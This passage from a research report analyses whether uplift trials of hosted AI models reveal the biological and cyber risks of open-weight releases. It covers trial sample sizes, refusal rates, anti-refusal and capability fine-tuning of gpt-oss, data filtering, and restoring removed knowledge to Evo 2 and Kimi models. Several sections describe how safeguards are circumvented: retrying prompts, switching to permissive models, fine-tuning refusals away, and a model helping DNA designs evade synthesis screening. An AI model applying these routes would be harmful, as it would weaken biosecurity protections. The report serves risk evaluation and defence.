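If each arm has *n* people and individual results have variance *v*, the success rate in one arm has variance *v*/*n*. An uplift is the difference between two arms' success rates, so its variance is 2*v*/*n*. If researchers run one trial for each form of access, each with its own control arm, the difference between the two uplifts involves four arms and has variance 4*v*/*n*. Reducing this to 2*v*/*n* requires twice as many people in each arm. There are also twice as many arms, so the two trials together need four times as many people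 as the original single trial.

This assumes that the difference between the forms of access is as large as the uplift itself. If it is half as large, the estimate has to be twice as precise, which multiplies the sample by four again, to 16 times what a single uplift trial needs.

Researchers would need many fewer participants if they put both forms of access into one trial with a shared control arm. The control group's success rate then cancels out, leaving a direct comparison between the two groups with models. The table uses the usual approximation, with the trial's base rate of 6.6% and an assumed doubling to 13.2% with the hosted model.

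| What researchers want to detect | Design | People per arm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model against no model (13.2% v 6.6%) | Two arms | 320 | 640 |
| Open weights add as much again (19.8% v 13.2%) | One trial, shared control | 495 | 1,485 |
| Open weights add as much again (19.8% v 13.2%) | Two trials, separate controls | 715 | 2,860 |
| Open weights add half as much (16.5% v 13.2%) | One trial, shared control | 1,820 | 5,460 |
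| Open weights add half as much (16.5% v 13.2%) | Two trials, separate controls | 2,710 | 10,840 |

A comparison between a published trial of a hosted model and a later trial of an open-weight one relies on separate control groups, usually with a few dozen people in each arm, so it can detect only a very large difference. Even if neither trial detects uplift, one form of access could still provide twice as much as the other.

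Most research groups could not run trials of this size. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that average, a trial with 2,860 people would cost about $36 million. The real figure would be lower because most of the costs are fixed, but METR considers staff a greater obstacle than money. The Active Site trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year.

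The difference between forms of access may also be larger than the hosted model's uplift, and so easier to detect. In the invented example from the previous section, the success rate was 7% with the hosted model's refusals and 15% with the same model without them. A trial would need only about 240 people per arm to detect that difference. The number needed therefore depends heavily on how often the hosted model would refuse the task.

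Existing trials vary factors other than whether a model is hosted or open-weight. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), has an internet-only control arm, as Active Site's trial did. Participants in the Active Site trial could also switch freely between companies' models, so it does not separate the effects of different hosted models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning study that compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3. It concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift in biology, and cites the small sample and an outlier as reasons for not concluding more. Those limitations are also reasons to leave open whether either model gives material uplift.

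Outside misuse research, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how a direct comparison might work. The pilot randomly assigned people to one of two hosted Claude models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and they spent eight hours making a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The same design could assign people to different forms of access instead of different models. It also measures progress continuously, which usually yields more information per person than recording only success or failure.

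### Description or statistical power

If adequate trials must be this large, the case for describing how people work with the AI, rather than testing a hypothesis, looks stronger. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report on the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, adds that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to mean much. Researchers should instead divide the work into segments, let everyone attempt each one, and record the kinds of mistakes people make and how they use the AI. In the pilot, observers saw an early version of the assistant tell volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, an error that a success rate would not have revealed.

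The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis illustrates the value of this approach. The planned statistics showed that few people had finished, and the notebooks and transcripts helped explain why. That explanation is also more useful than the statistics for judging a different model, because researchers can check whether that model makes the same mistakes.

The Los Alamos advice on sample size is less convincing. Its rule of thumb is a treatment group about as large as one divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group would have about 100 people, which is meant to be enough to catch uplift that occurs 1% of the time. But if each person has a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing at least one success. It takes about 300 people to raise this to 95%, and a single success would not show that the model caused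 it.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also recommends tasks that few or none of the control participants can complete, which leaves room for uplift to appear. This works if the model helps a lot. If participants with the model rarely succeed either, the researchers get only a handful of successes in each arm, as Active Site did.

The closest thing to a reply is the Active Site co-author's account for METR, though it does not address the Los Alamos paper. The co-author credits the randomised trial with two things that a purely descriptive study would have struggled to do: leading several forecasters and experts to lower their estimates of risk, and establishing how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. The co-author also accepts that such trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools.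 For studies that can't be large, McCaslin and colleagues sensibly recommend stating clearly what the sample does and does not have the power to show.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Both accept that nobody can run a full trial for every release. Four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was under way. The Los Alamos researchers want one or more large experiments, possibly run by a consortium, from which others can derive cheap tests for each new model. The co-author wants randomised trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use in between.

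For open weights, the timing of a trial matters more than the choice of method. METR limits the proposal for periodic trials to releases that are to some degree reversible. With a hosted model, a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable until a trial shows whether the safeguards need tightening. With open weights, a trial must finish before the release to inform the decision. If that trial is too small to exclude a doubling, the results of a better one after release will come too late to act on.

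## Which safeguards were switched on during the trials

Findings from a hosted-model trial apply to open-weight models only if refusals did not hold back the participants. Some participants used the same safeguarded product as the public, others used models without safety classifiers, and a few used a version that did not refuse. Two studies from early 2024 cover both ends of this range. Their models are obsolete, so their findings no longer show what current AI can do, but the studies still show how refusals can affect a trial's results.

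### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports on an exercise with two models from summer 2023, called LLM A and LLM B. Both models had their ordinary safeguards. Twelve teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one also had LLM A and one also had LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

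Four experts in biology and four in security rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers calculated each plan's viability score as the geometric mean of its biological and operational ratings (the square root of their product). This penalises plans with uneven ratings. For example, ratings of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, while two ratings of 3 give 3.0.

| Teams | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Viability | Difference from internet only |
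|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 | |
| With LLM A | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 | +0.12 (P = 0.87) |
| With LLM B | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 | −0.56 (P = 0.25) |
| Both models combined | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.30 | −0.22 (P = 0.64) |

No plan came close to being usable, and the models made no statistically significant difference. The researchers estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point. Their figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 for the combined effect, so the exercise does not rule out a modest benefit.

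LLM A refused many detailed questions. After losing some time to it, its users went back to search engines, so for much of the exercise they were in effect working with only the internet. One team found LLM A "hard to even use as a research assistant". Mouton and colleagues think this probably explains why the LLM A teams scored about the same as the internet-only teams.

The teams complained most about refusals on biology. LLM A's teams scored half a point lower than the internet-only teams on biological feasibility and 0.88 points higher on operational feasibility, which is consistent with that complaint. But neither difference is statistically significant, and one team, rated 1.25 on biology, accounts for the entire gap in biological feasibility.

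The LLM B teams had the lowest average, which is harder to explain by refusals because LLM B discussed an attack more readily and one team said it could "easily get around its safeguards". The teams sometimes needed four or five attempts to get an answer, then had to check it, and may have passed on errors they missed. If LLM A had answered everything, its users might have had the same problem.

RAND also added three teams to one scenario. Two with little experience of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting past safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Judging by the chat logs, it succeeded mainly by reading academic papers carefully, and its skill at getting past safeguards had little to do with the result. Its score is somewhat inflated because experts did not formally discuss its plan, a step that lowered the other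 plans' ratings by more than half a point on average.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that these models could not help with attack planning. The exercise did not establish this for LLM A, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered. They do state that they did not test fine-tuned models or models without guardrails. Anyone who cites the result in favour of publishing weights is therefore applying it to a case they expressly excluded.

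### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts assigned to GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version, so only the expert half of the evidence on GPT-4 concerns a model without refusals.

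Participants had five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological threat to releasing it. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in completeness | Conversations with a refusal or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research, no refusals | 0.88 | 0.82 | 3 (about 1%) |
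| Students | Standard | 0.25 | 0.41 | 30 (about 10%) |

None of these gains is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, which would have required no correction. It also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but the differences were not significant. With about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI argues that conventional significance tests suit this work poorly because they guard against false alarms, when missing a real danger may do far more harm.

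The gap between 0.88 and 0.25 can't be attributed to refusals alone. The experts also knew more biology and asked more detailed questions. Their version of GPT-4 differed in other ways, such as giving longer lists and citing sources more readily, some of them invented. The students used language models much more often in daily life.

A rough calculation suggests that refusals explain only part of the gap. Suppose that the tenth of student conversations containing a refusal gave no help at all, and that the others helped as much as they would have done anyway. Without refusals, the students' gain would then have been:

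0.25 ÷ 0.9 = 0.28

Refusals could account for the whole gap only if they blocked about 72% of the help that students could have received. The 10% count probably understates their effect, since students spent much time trying to get around the safeguards and may have stopped asking certain questions, but it is still far below 72%. On two of the five tasks, students with the standard version also matched the experts who had only the internet, so the safeguards did not make the model useless to them.

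Randomly giving half the GPT-4 students the research version would have isolated the effect of refusals. OpenAI understandably restricted that version to the vetted experts for security reasons, so the study lacks this comparison, which would have been the most useful one. Of the participants in these two early studies, the experts were closest to the situation of someone with unrestricted weights, but they could not train the model further and used it without browsing or data-analysis tools.

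### Turning off the classifiers leaves the refusal training

The models that Hong and colleagues used in the Active Site trial ran without safety classifiers. They still had their refusal training, so they were not helpful-only models and could still decline requests.

The difference can be large. In one set of results in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a filter blocked 40% of all tasks before they reached the model, and the model refused another 20%. With the filter off, the model would still have refused at least that 20%, and probably more, because it would also have received the tasks that the filter had blocked. SecureBio used the same intermediate setting in April 2026, when it tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological filter disabled.

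Which safeguards were on probably made little difference in the Active Site trial. Its tasks were harmless, so refusal training was unlikely to block requests about them, and participants could switch to another company's model if one refused. The wrong advice they received about cloning came from gaps in the models' knowledge, not from refusals.

A trial with harmless tasks and active filters could still lose a fair amount of help to refusals. According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than tasks with a concealed biological hazard. Researchers therefore need to count refusals rather than assume that a safe task avoids them.

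Each setting also leaves something unmeasured that matters for open weights.

| Safeguards | Participants | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | Teams in Mouton and colleagues; students in OpenAI | What the same people would achieve if the model answered everything |
| Classifiers off, refusal training intact | Novices in Hong and colleagues | How much the model would help with openly dangerous requests |
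| No refusals | Experts in OpenAI | What less expert people would achieve, and what further training and tools would add |

Researchers who test a model on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks assume that it knows as much about the dangerous tasks as about the harmless ones. That assumption is reasonable if developers rely on refusals alone, but doubtful if they also remove dangerous material from the training data. That protection remains in the weights when someone downloads them, so a trial with harmless tasks could overstate how much the model would help with dangerous ones.

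### How often models refuse dangerous questions

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. SecureBio maintains the benchmark, which contains 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates. Under its rules, a model should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from a member of the public, because 249 relate to catastrophic harm and 149 concern legitimate research that is open to misuse. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless. The researchers gave each model every prompt ten times, and three smaller models judged whether each response contained the requested information.

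They tested four of the hosted models again on 2 July, only weeks after the first test.

| Model | Access | Dangerous prompts refused, first test | On 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hosted | 96.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Hosted | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Open-weight | 47.1% | |
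| GLM 5.2 | Open-weight | 33.4% | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open-weight | 5.6% | |

GPT-oss-120B had the highest refusal rate of any open-weight model in the comparison. Some hosted models refused only a minority of the dangerous prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9% to 12% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious, answered 76%, and the questions it wrongly refused were mostly about subjects close to dangerous ones.

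Providers can quickly change the safeguards on a hosted model, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first test, all its refusals came from the model itself, but by July almost all came from a filter in the API. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the higher refusal rate to the new filter, which did not increase refusals of harmless questions. If a trial had run from May to July, its later participants would have faced much stricter safeguards than its earlier ones, even though the model's name stayed the same.

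Newer open models may refuse more than those in SecureBio's comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives BioTIER refusal rates for 13 open models, including 77.1% for Muse Glimmer, 64.6% for Reflection's own Beam and 61.3% for GPT-oss-120B. The other ten refused 35.9% or less. These figures are not directly comparable with SecureBio's, because Reflection used different models as judges and ran each prompt three times. GPT-oss-120B's refusal rate was 14 points higher in Reflection's evaluation than in SecureBio's, although its weights were the same, so a difference of that size between two reports may come from the testing alone.

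BioTIER measures how a model responds to one direct question in English. Marshall and colleagues did not test follow-up questions or attempts to get around the safeguards, or check whether the answers were correct. A determined participant in a trial would probably meet fewer lasting refusals than the scores suggest. A model may also behave differently as an agent, carrying out a task in steps with tools. Reflection gave Beam an agentic task that involved getting DNA designs past the screening that synthesis companies use. Beam refused none of the attempts that Reflection scored, although it had refused nearly two thirds of BioTIER's dangerous prompts.

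People outside a trial can also take a refused question to another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and a combination of six models raised the total to 388. Marshall and colleagues conclude that one provider's strict safeguards protect only partially while other capable models are more permissive. Trials that confine people to a single heavily guarded model may therefore measure the effect of a restriction that real users could avoid.

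### When hosted safeguards hide uplift

Critics of hosted-model trials can argue that safeguards make them underestimate the uplift from open weights. The refusal rates give a rough idea of how large the error could be. As in the invented example of a trial with refusals on, suppose that a refusal yields no help, and that people's gain is proportional to the share of requests the model answers. The trial then measures:

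measured gain = (1 − refusal rate) × gain without refusals

The true gain would be 20 times the measured gain at Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate of 95%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would be 1.8 times at the first test's refusal rate and 3.8 times at the July rate. It would be 1.1 times at the roughly 10% rate typical of Gemini 2.5. Most models refuse less than 2% of requests for harmless tasks, so the correction there is negligible.

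These multipliers are crude. People rephrase questions and find other sources, which reduces the error, but a refusal at one essential step may hinder them more than its share of the requests suggests. The multipliers still show that no single correction suits all hosted-model trials, because the size of the error depends on the model, the task and even the month.

The argument that safeguards hid uplift is strongest for LLM A in the RAND exercise, because users reported that refusals drove them back to search engines. Even there, it shows only that the exercise could have missed uplift. Teams with LLM B, which answered more readily, did no better, so an unrestricted model of that generation might still have added little. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's students, who met refusals in about a tenth of their conversations, and very weak for OpenAI's experts, whose version of GPT-4 was meant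 to answer everything.

The argument that safeguards lowered the measured uplift is also weak for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with safeguards. This is another reason to consider what participants experienced as well as which safeguards were nominally on.

Refusals probably don't explain the null result in the Active Site trial. The classifiers were off, the tasks were harmless, and participants could use Gemini 2.5, which seldom refused even dangerous questions when SecureBio tested it a year later. Removing the remaining refusals would not have corrected the models' mistakes about DNA or improved the novices' lab technique. Hong and colleagues still warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, citing the possible effects of newer models, greater skill with AI and additional tools. Anyone arguing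 that open weights would have helped these novices more has to show that users could make the model more capable, or could use it more effectively than the participants did.

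## What fine-tuning changes once the weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the model further. If that training makes it more capable than the hosted model tested in a trial, the trial's result is no longer an upper limit on how much the open model could help people. Anti-refusal fine-tuning, which stops a model declining requests, mostly leaves its ability unchanged, but capability fine-tuning can make it better at a particular field.

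### Fewer refusals or more ability

Trials of helpful-only models, such as the expert half of OpenAI's 2024 study, already test roughly the equivalent of a model that has lost its refusals. Users need no machine-learning skill to get one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that other people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

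Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that anti-refusal fine-tuning cut the refusals of the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to nearly 0% on unsafe requests. The model kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The effect on other test scores depended on how often the released model refused the questions. It scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it always refused, while the versions without refusals could answer questions about every stage of the process. Most of OpenAI's other biology tests use harmless stand-ins, which the released model rarely refused, so anti-refusal training could do little to raise those scores.

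Capability fine-tuning may go beyond anything a trial has tested. It takes computing power, suitable data and people who know how to use both, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. But a novice does not have to do the training. The same skills are useful in legitimate science and security work, so a company or university might improve a model for that work and publish the result for anyone to download. A novice is then limited by the skill of the most capable group willing to share its work.

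### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build an equally good model from scratch. To simulate this adversary, they trained the model with OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They produced one version for each field and released neither.

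The biology version got extra training on web browsing and specialist data, some of it aimed at the model's weakest skill, finding errors in laboratory protocols. The researchers compared it with a helpful-only version of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
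|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

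The baselines differ in strictness. The 80% baseline for tacit knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers combined. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile. Debugging protocols was much harder for the models, and none reached the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA.

That shortfall strongly influenced the decision to release. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has High capability if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI, notes that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. The skill ProtocolQA tests is also relevant to uplift, because many novices in the Active Site trial went wrong in cloning after bad advice, and a model that could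 reliably spot mistakes might have corrected them.

SecureBio ran four further sets of questions, on pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and rare expert knowledge. Wallace and colleagues report that, on average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also set design and agent tasks and did manual red-teaming. In its model card, OpenAI rates the fine-tuned model below o3 overall in reliability and depth.

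Fine-tuning improved the model's cybersecurity performance very little. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve hidden text. On professional-level challenges held out of training, its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and ended three points below o3's. No model completed any of five attacks on simulated networks without hints. Other methods of drawing out more ability added at most four points.

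Wallace and colleagues give a convincing explanation. The released model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and browsing seldom turned up anything useful. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, which have little to do with security. The model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, and further training on a few hundred hacking challenges did not fix these weaknesses.

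Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. They think a well-funded group could make that many attempts when searching open-source code offline, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. With downloaded weights, no provider would see the failed attempts.

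### How far the gpt-oss results reach

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. This makes it easier to apply the results of hosted-model trials to open weights, because a hosted trial can give participants a helpful-only model with web search. Such a model would provide most of what OpenAI's hypothetical adversary gained from its large computing budget.

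The results also allow a rough version of the ceiling argument. Participants in the Active Site trial used hosted models of about o3's generation. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss is no better than those models, it should not give similar novices much more than that trial's upper bound, a risk ratio of 2.62, on similar tasks. Few other open models have this much evidence linking them to a hosted trial, but the ceiling is loose and the linking evidence consists entirely of test scores.

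Wallace and colleagues had no human participants, so they did not measure uplift. They note that their tests also leave out ease of use and the rate of invented facts. Without browsing, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 49% of questions about people, compared with 36% for OpenAI's hosted o4-mini. If it is equally unreliable about laboratory work, novices may get less help from it than its best scores suggest. Tests of altered models with human participants are rare, but an early exception is a 2023 hackathon that used a fine-tuned Llama model.

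The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, which they acknowledge understates the worst those models could do. The omission strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, since its rivals would have scored higher with the same treatment. But the study cannot show that open models in general scored below o3, because a fine-tuned Kimi K2 might have scored above it.

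The specialist training data was also fairly small and patchy. For instance, it included many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were basic, and the researchers did not try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. These gaps could make the model look less dangerous than it might become.

Outside reviewers improved OpenAI's study, but they worked within narrow limits. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it needed the company's approval to publish its review. METR judges that OpenAI carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal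 thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close the fine-tuned model or o3 came to the High threshold, although they can see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3.

METR also notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights.

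### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals will not reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned. Developers therefore sometimes filter hazardous documents out of the data used in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. How much this narrows the gap between hosted and open models depends on whether users can teach the model what the developer left out.

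The most encouraging evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data that included text related to biological threats and others on data with that text filtered out. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. By the researchers' measure, they were more than ten times as resistant as models with existing safeguards added after pre-training.

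This result may not hold for the strongest open models. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model may infer more from the training data that remains after filtering. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so someone with the right documents, or a search tool to find them, could supply the missing knowledge without any fine-tuning.

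OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to point the other way. The company roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biological data in pre-training, and Wallace and colleagues expected the model to perform worse than o4-mini, which had no such reduction. After anti-refusal training, the two models performed similarly on both biology and general tests. The researchers conclude that the reduction had no substantial effect, and suggest that adversaries may not gain much in a short time by training the model on more biology data.

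The two findings are compatible, because halving the biology in a model's training data is very different from removing it. A model that sees half as many biology papers can still learn most of what the omitted papers contain, since scientific texts repeat each other a lot. OpenAI also filtered out hazardous documents, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of that filter. Wallace and colleagues list restoring those documents as one way an adversary might get further than they did.

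Filtering has held up less well in genome models, which learn from DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the missing ability fine-tuning would restore. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on a single high-end chip, the model predicted the sequences of a virus it had not been trained on about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data.

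This worked only when the new training data included close relatives of that virus. For more distant relatives, much longer training improved the predictions by about a fifth in one case and made no significant difference in another. Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model could rank mutations by their effects on viral proteins. About 29 chip-hours, which cost perhaps $100 to rent, raised the average correlation with laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164. That nearly matched a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses, but the correlation is weak and accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings.

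*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly partial recovery. The researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. On those 12, its median perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version, fine-tuned on viruses that infect only bacteria, reached 3.73, so general effects of fine-tuning could account for about a third of the improvement. The difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

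Black and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies, although it had not been trained on that virus. Given one mutation that does and one that does not, the model would rank the first higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A specialised tool did better, at 80%, though Black and colleagues point out that one fine-tuned genome model might serve for many tasks they did not test. They also had to reduce how much sequence the model could process at once, which may have hurt its performance.

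Both teams showed that a small budget is enough to partly undo data exclusion, but neither showed that the altered model would help anyone do harm. Genome models may also be easier to repair than chatbots, because the missing sequences are in public databases, already in the format the model needs. Wei and colleagues note that filtering has sometimes proved robust in language models.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

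The Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to hacking in October 2026. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company then removed security-related material from two later stages of training, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on everything.

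Moonshot's in-house test gives a model the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw and three attempts to exploit it. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

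All four percentages are what a test with 21 tasks would produce.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% | 19 |

A test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit, but if there were 21, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks. A difference that small could easily be chance, unlike the rise from Kimi K3's seven tasks to 17.

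Even taken at face value, the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Maier reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights, which is a claim about marginal risk rather than harmlessness. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that the released model still matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

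Moonshot's comparison also covers only the model as released. It does not show how much of the lost ability users could restore through fine-tuning, and security material to train on is easy to find.

The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* probably has to do with what each team removed and when. O'Brien and colleagues kept specialised knowledge out from the beginning of training. Moonshot started from a finished model, removed material only from the later stages, and tried to suppress a skill that overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A developer can leave out facts about a pathogen and still have a good general assistant, but it is hard to see how anyone could train a model that is excellent at programming without also making it good at finding bugs.

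### How much further determined users could go

Wallace and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning adds little to a model that has already had extensive training. Their adversary had millions of dollars and OpenAI's own methods, yet the hacking score hardly changed, and most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. But such tests may understate what determined users achieve over time, because OpenAI studied one model for a short period before release, whereas people who have the weights can fine-tune them again whenever better data or methods appear.

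Kimi K3.1 Pro is strong evidence for the second possibility, at least in cybersecurity. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage that follows pre-training and shapes how a model uses what it knows. In July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with other models at writing exploits, and The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Three months later, further training had raised its score on Moonshot's test from 33.3% to 81%, even with the security material removed. The July result was therefore a poor guide to what Kimi K3 could do after more training.

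This result and the gpt-oss study both fit the view that general ability was the bottleneck, although they seem to conflict. Wallace and colleagues found that their model failed at hacking mainly because it was a poor agent, and a few hundred specialised hacking challenges do not supply that general ability. A great deal of broad training can, which would explain why the hacking score of Moonshot's model rose along with everything else when it was trained across hundreds of fields.

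Broad training is expensive. Moonshot has not said what it spent, but the adversary in OpenAI's study might not be able to afford it. It is therefore reasonable to expect fine-tuning to add little for criminals or small groups that have to do the work themselves. But Moonshot published the new weights in November, so they can download the results of training they could never have paid for. This is almost exactly what happens in METR's start-up hypothetical, which OpenAI left outside the scope of the review.

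Fine-tuning may add less in biology than in cybersecurity. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can when a program either runs or crashes. Testing a laboratory protocol takes days and costs money, and OpenAI's targeted training on protocol errors did not bring the model up to the experts' level. The case for expecting small gains is therefore stronger in biology, although it rests mainly on one developer's study of one model from 2025. Public tests of similar depth are hard to find for the open models of 2026, which are much stronger.

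The argument from a hosted trial to an open release therefore rests on a premise about capability that holds only for a limited time. In a trial, a helpful-only model with web search can reasonably stand in for the version of gpt-oss that a well-funded adversary could have made in August 2025. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models that other developers may since have built from the same weights, and a developer who publishes weights cannot control what those models will be.

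## Tools and software agents that the trials did not include

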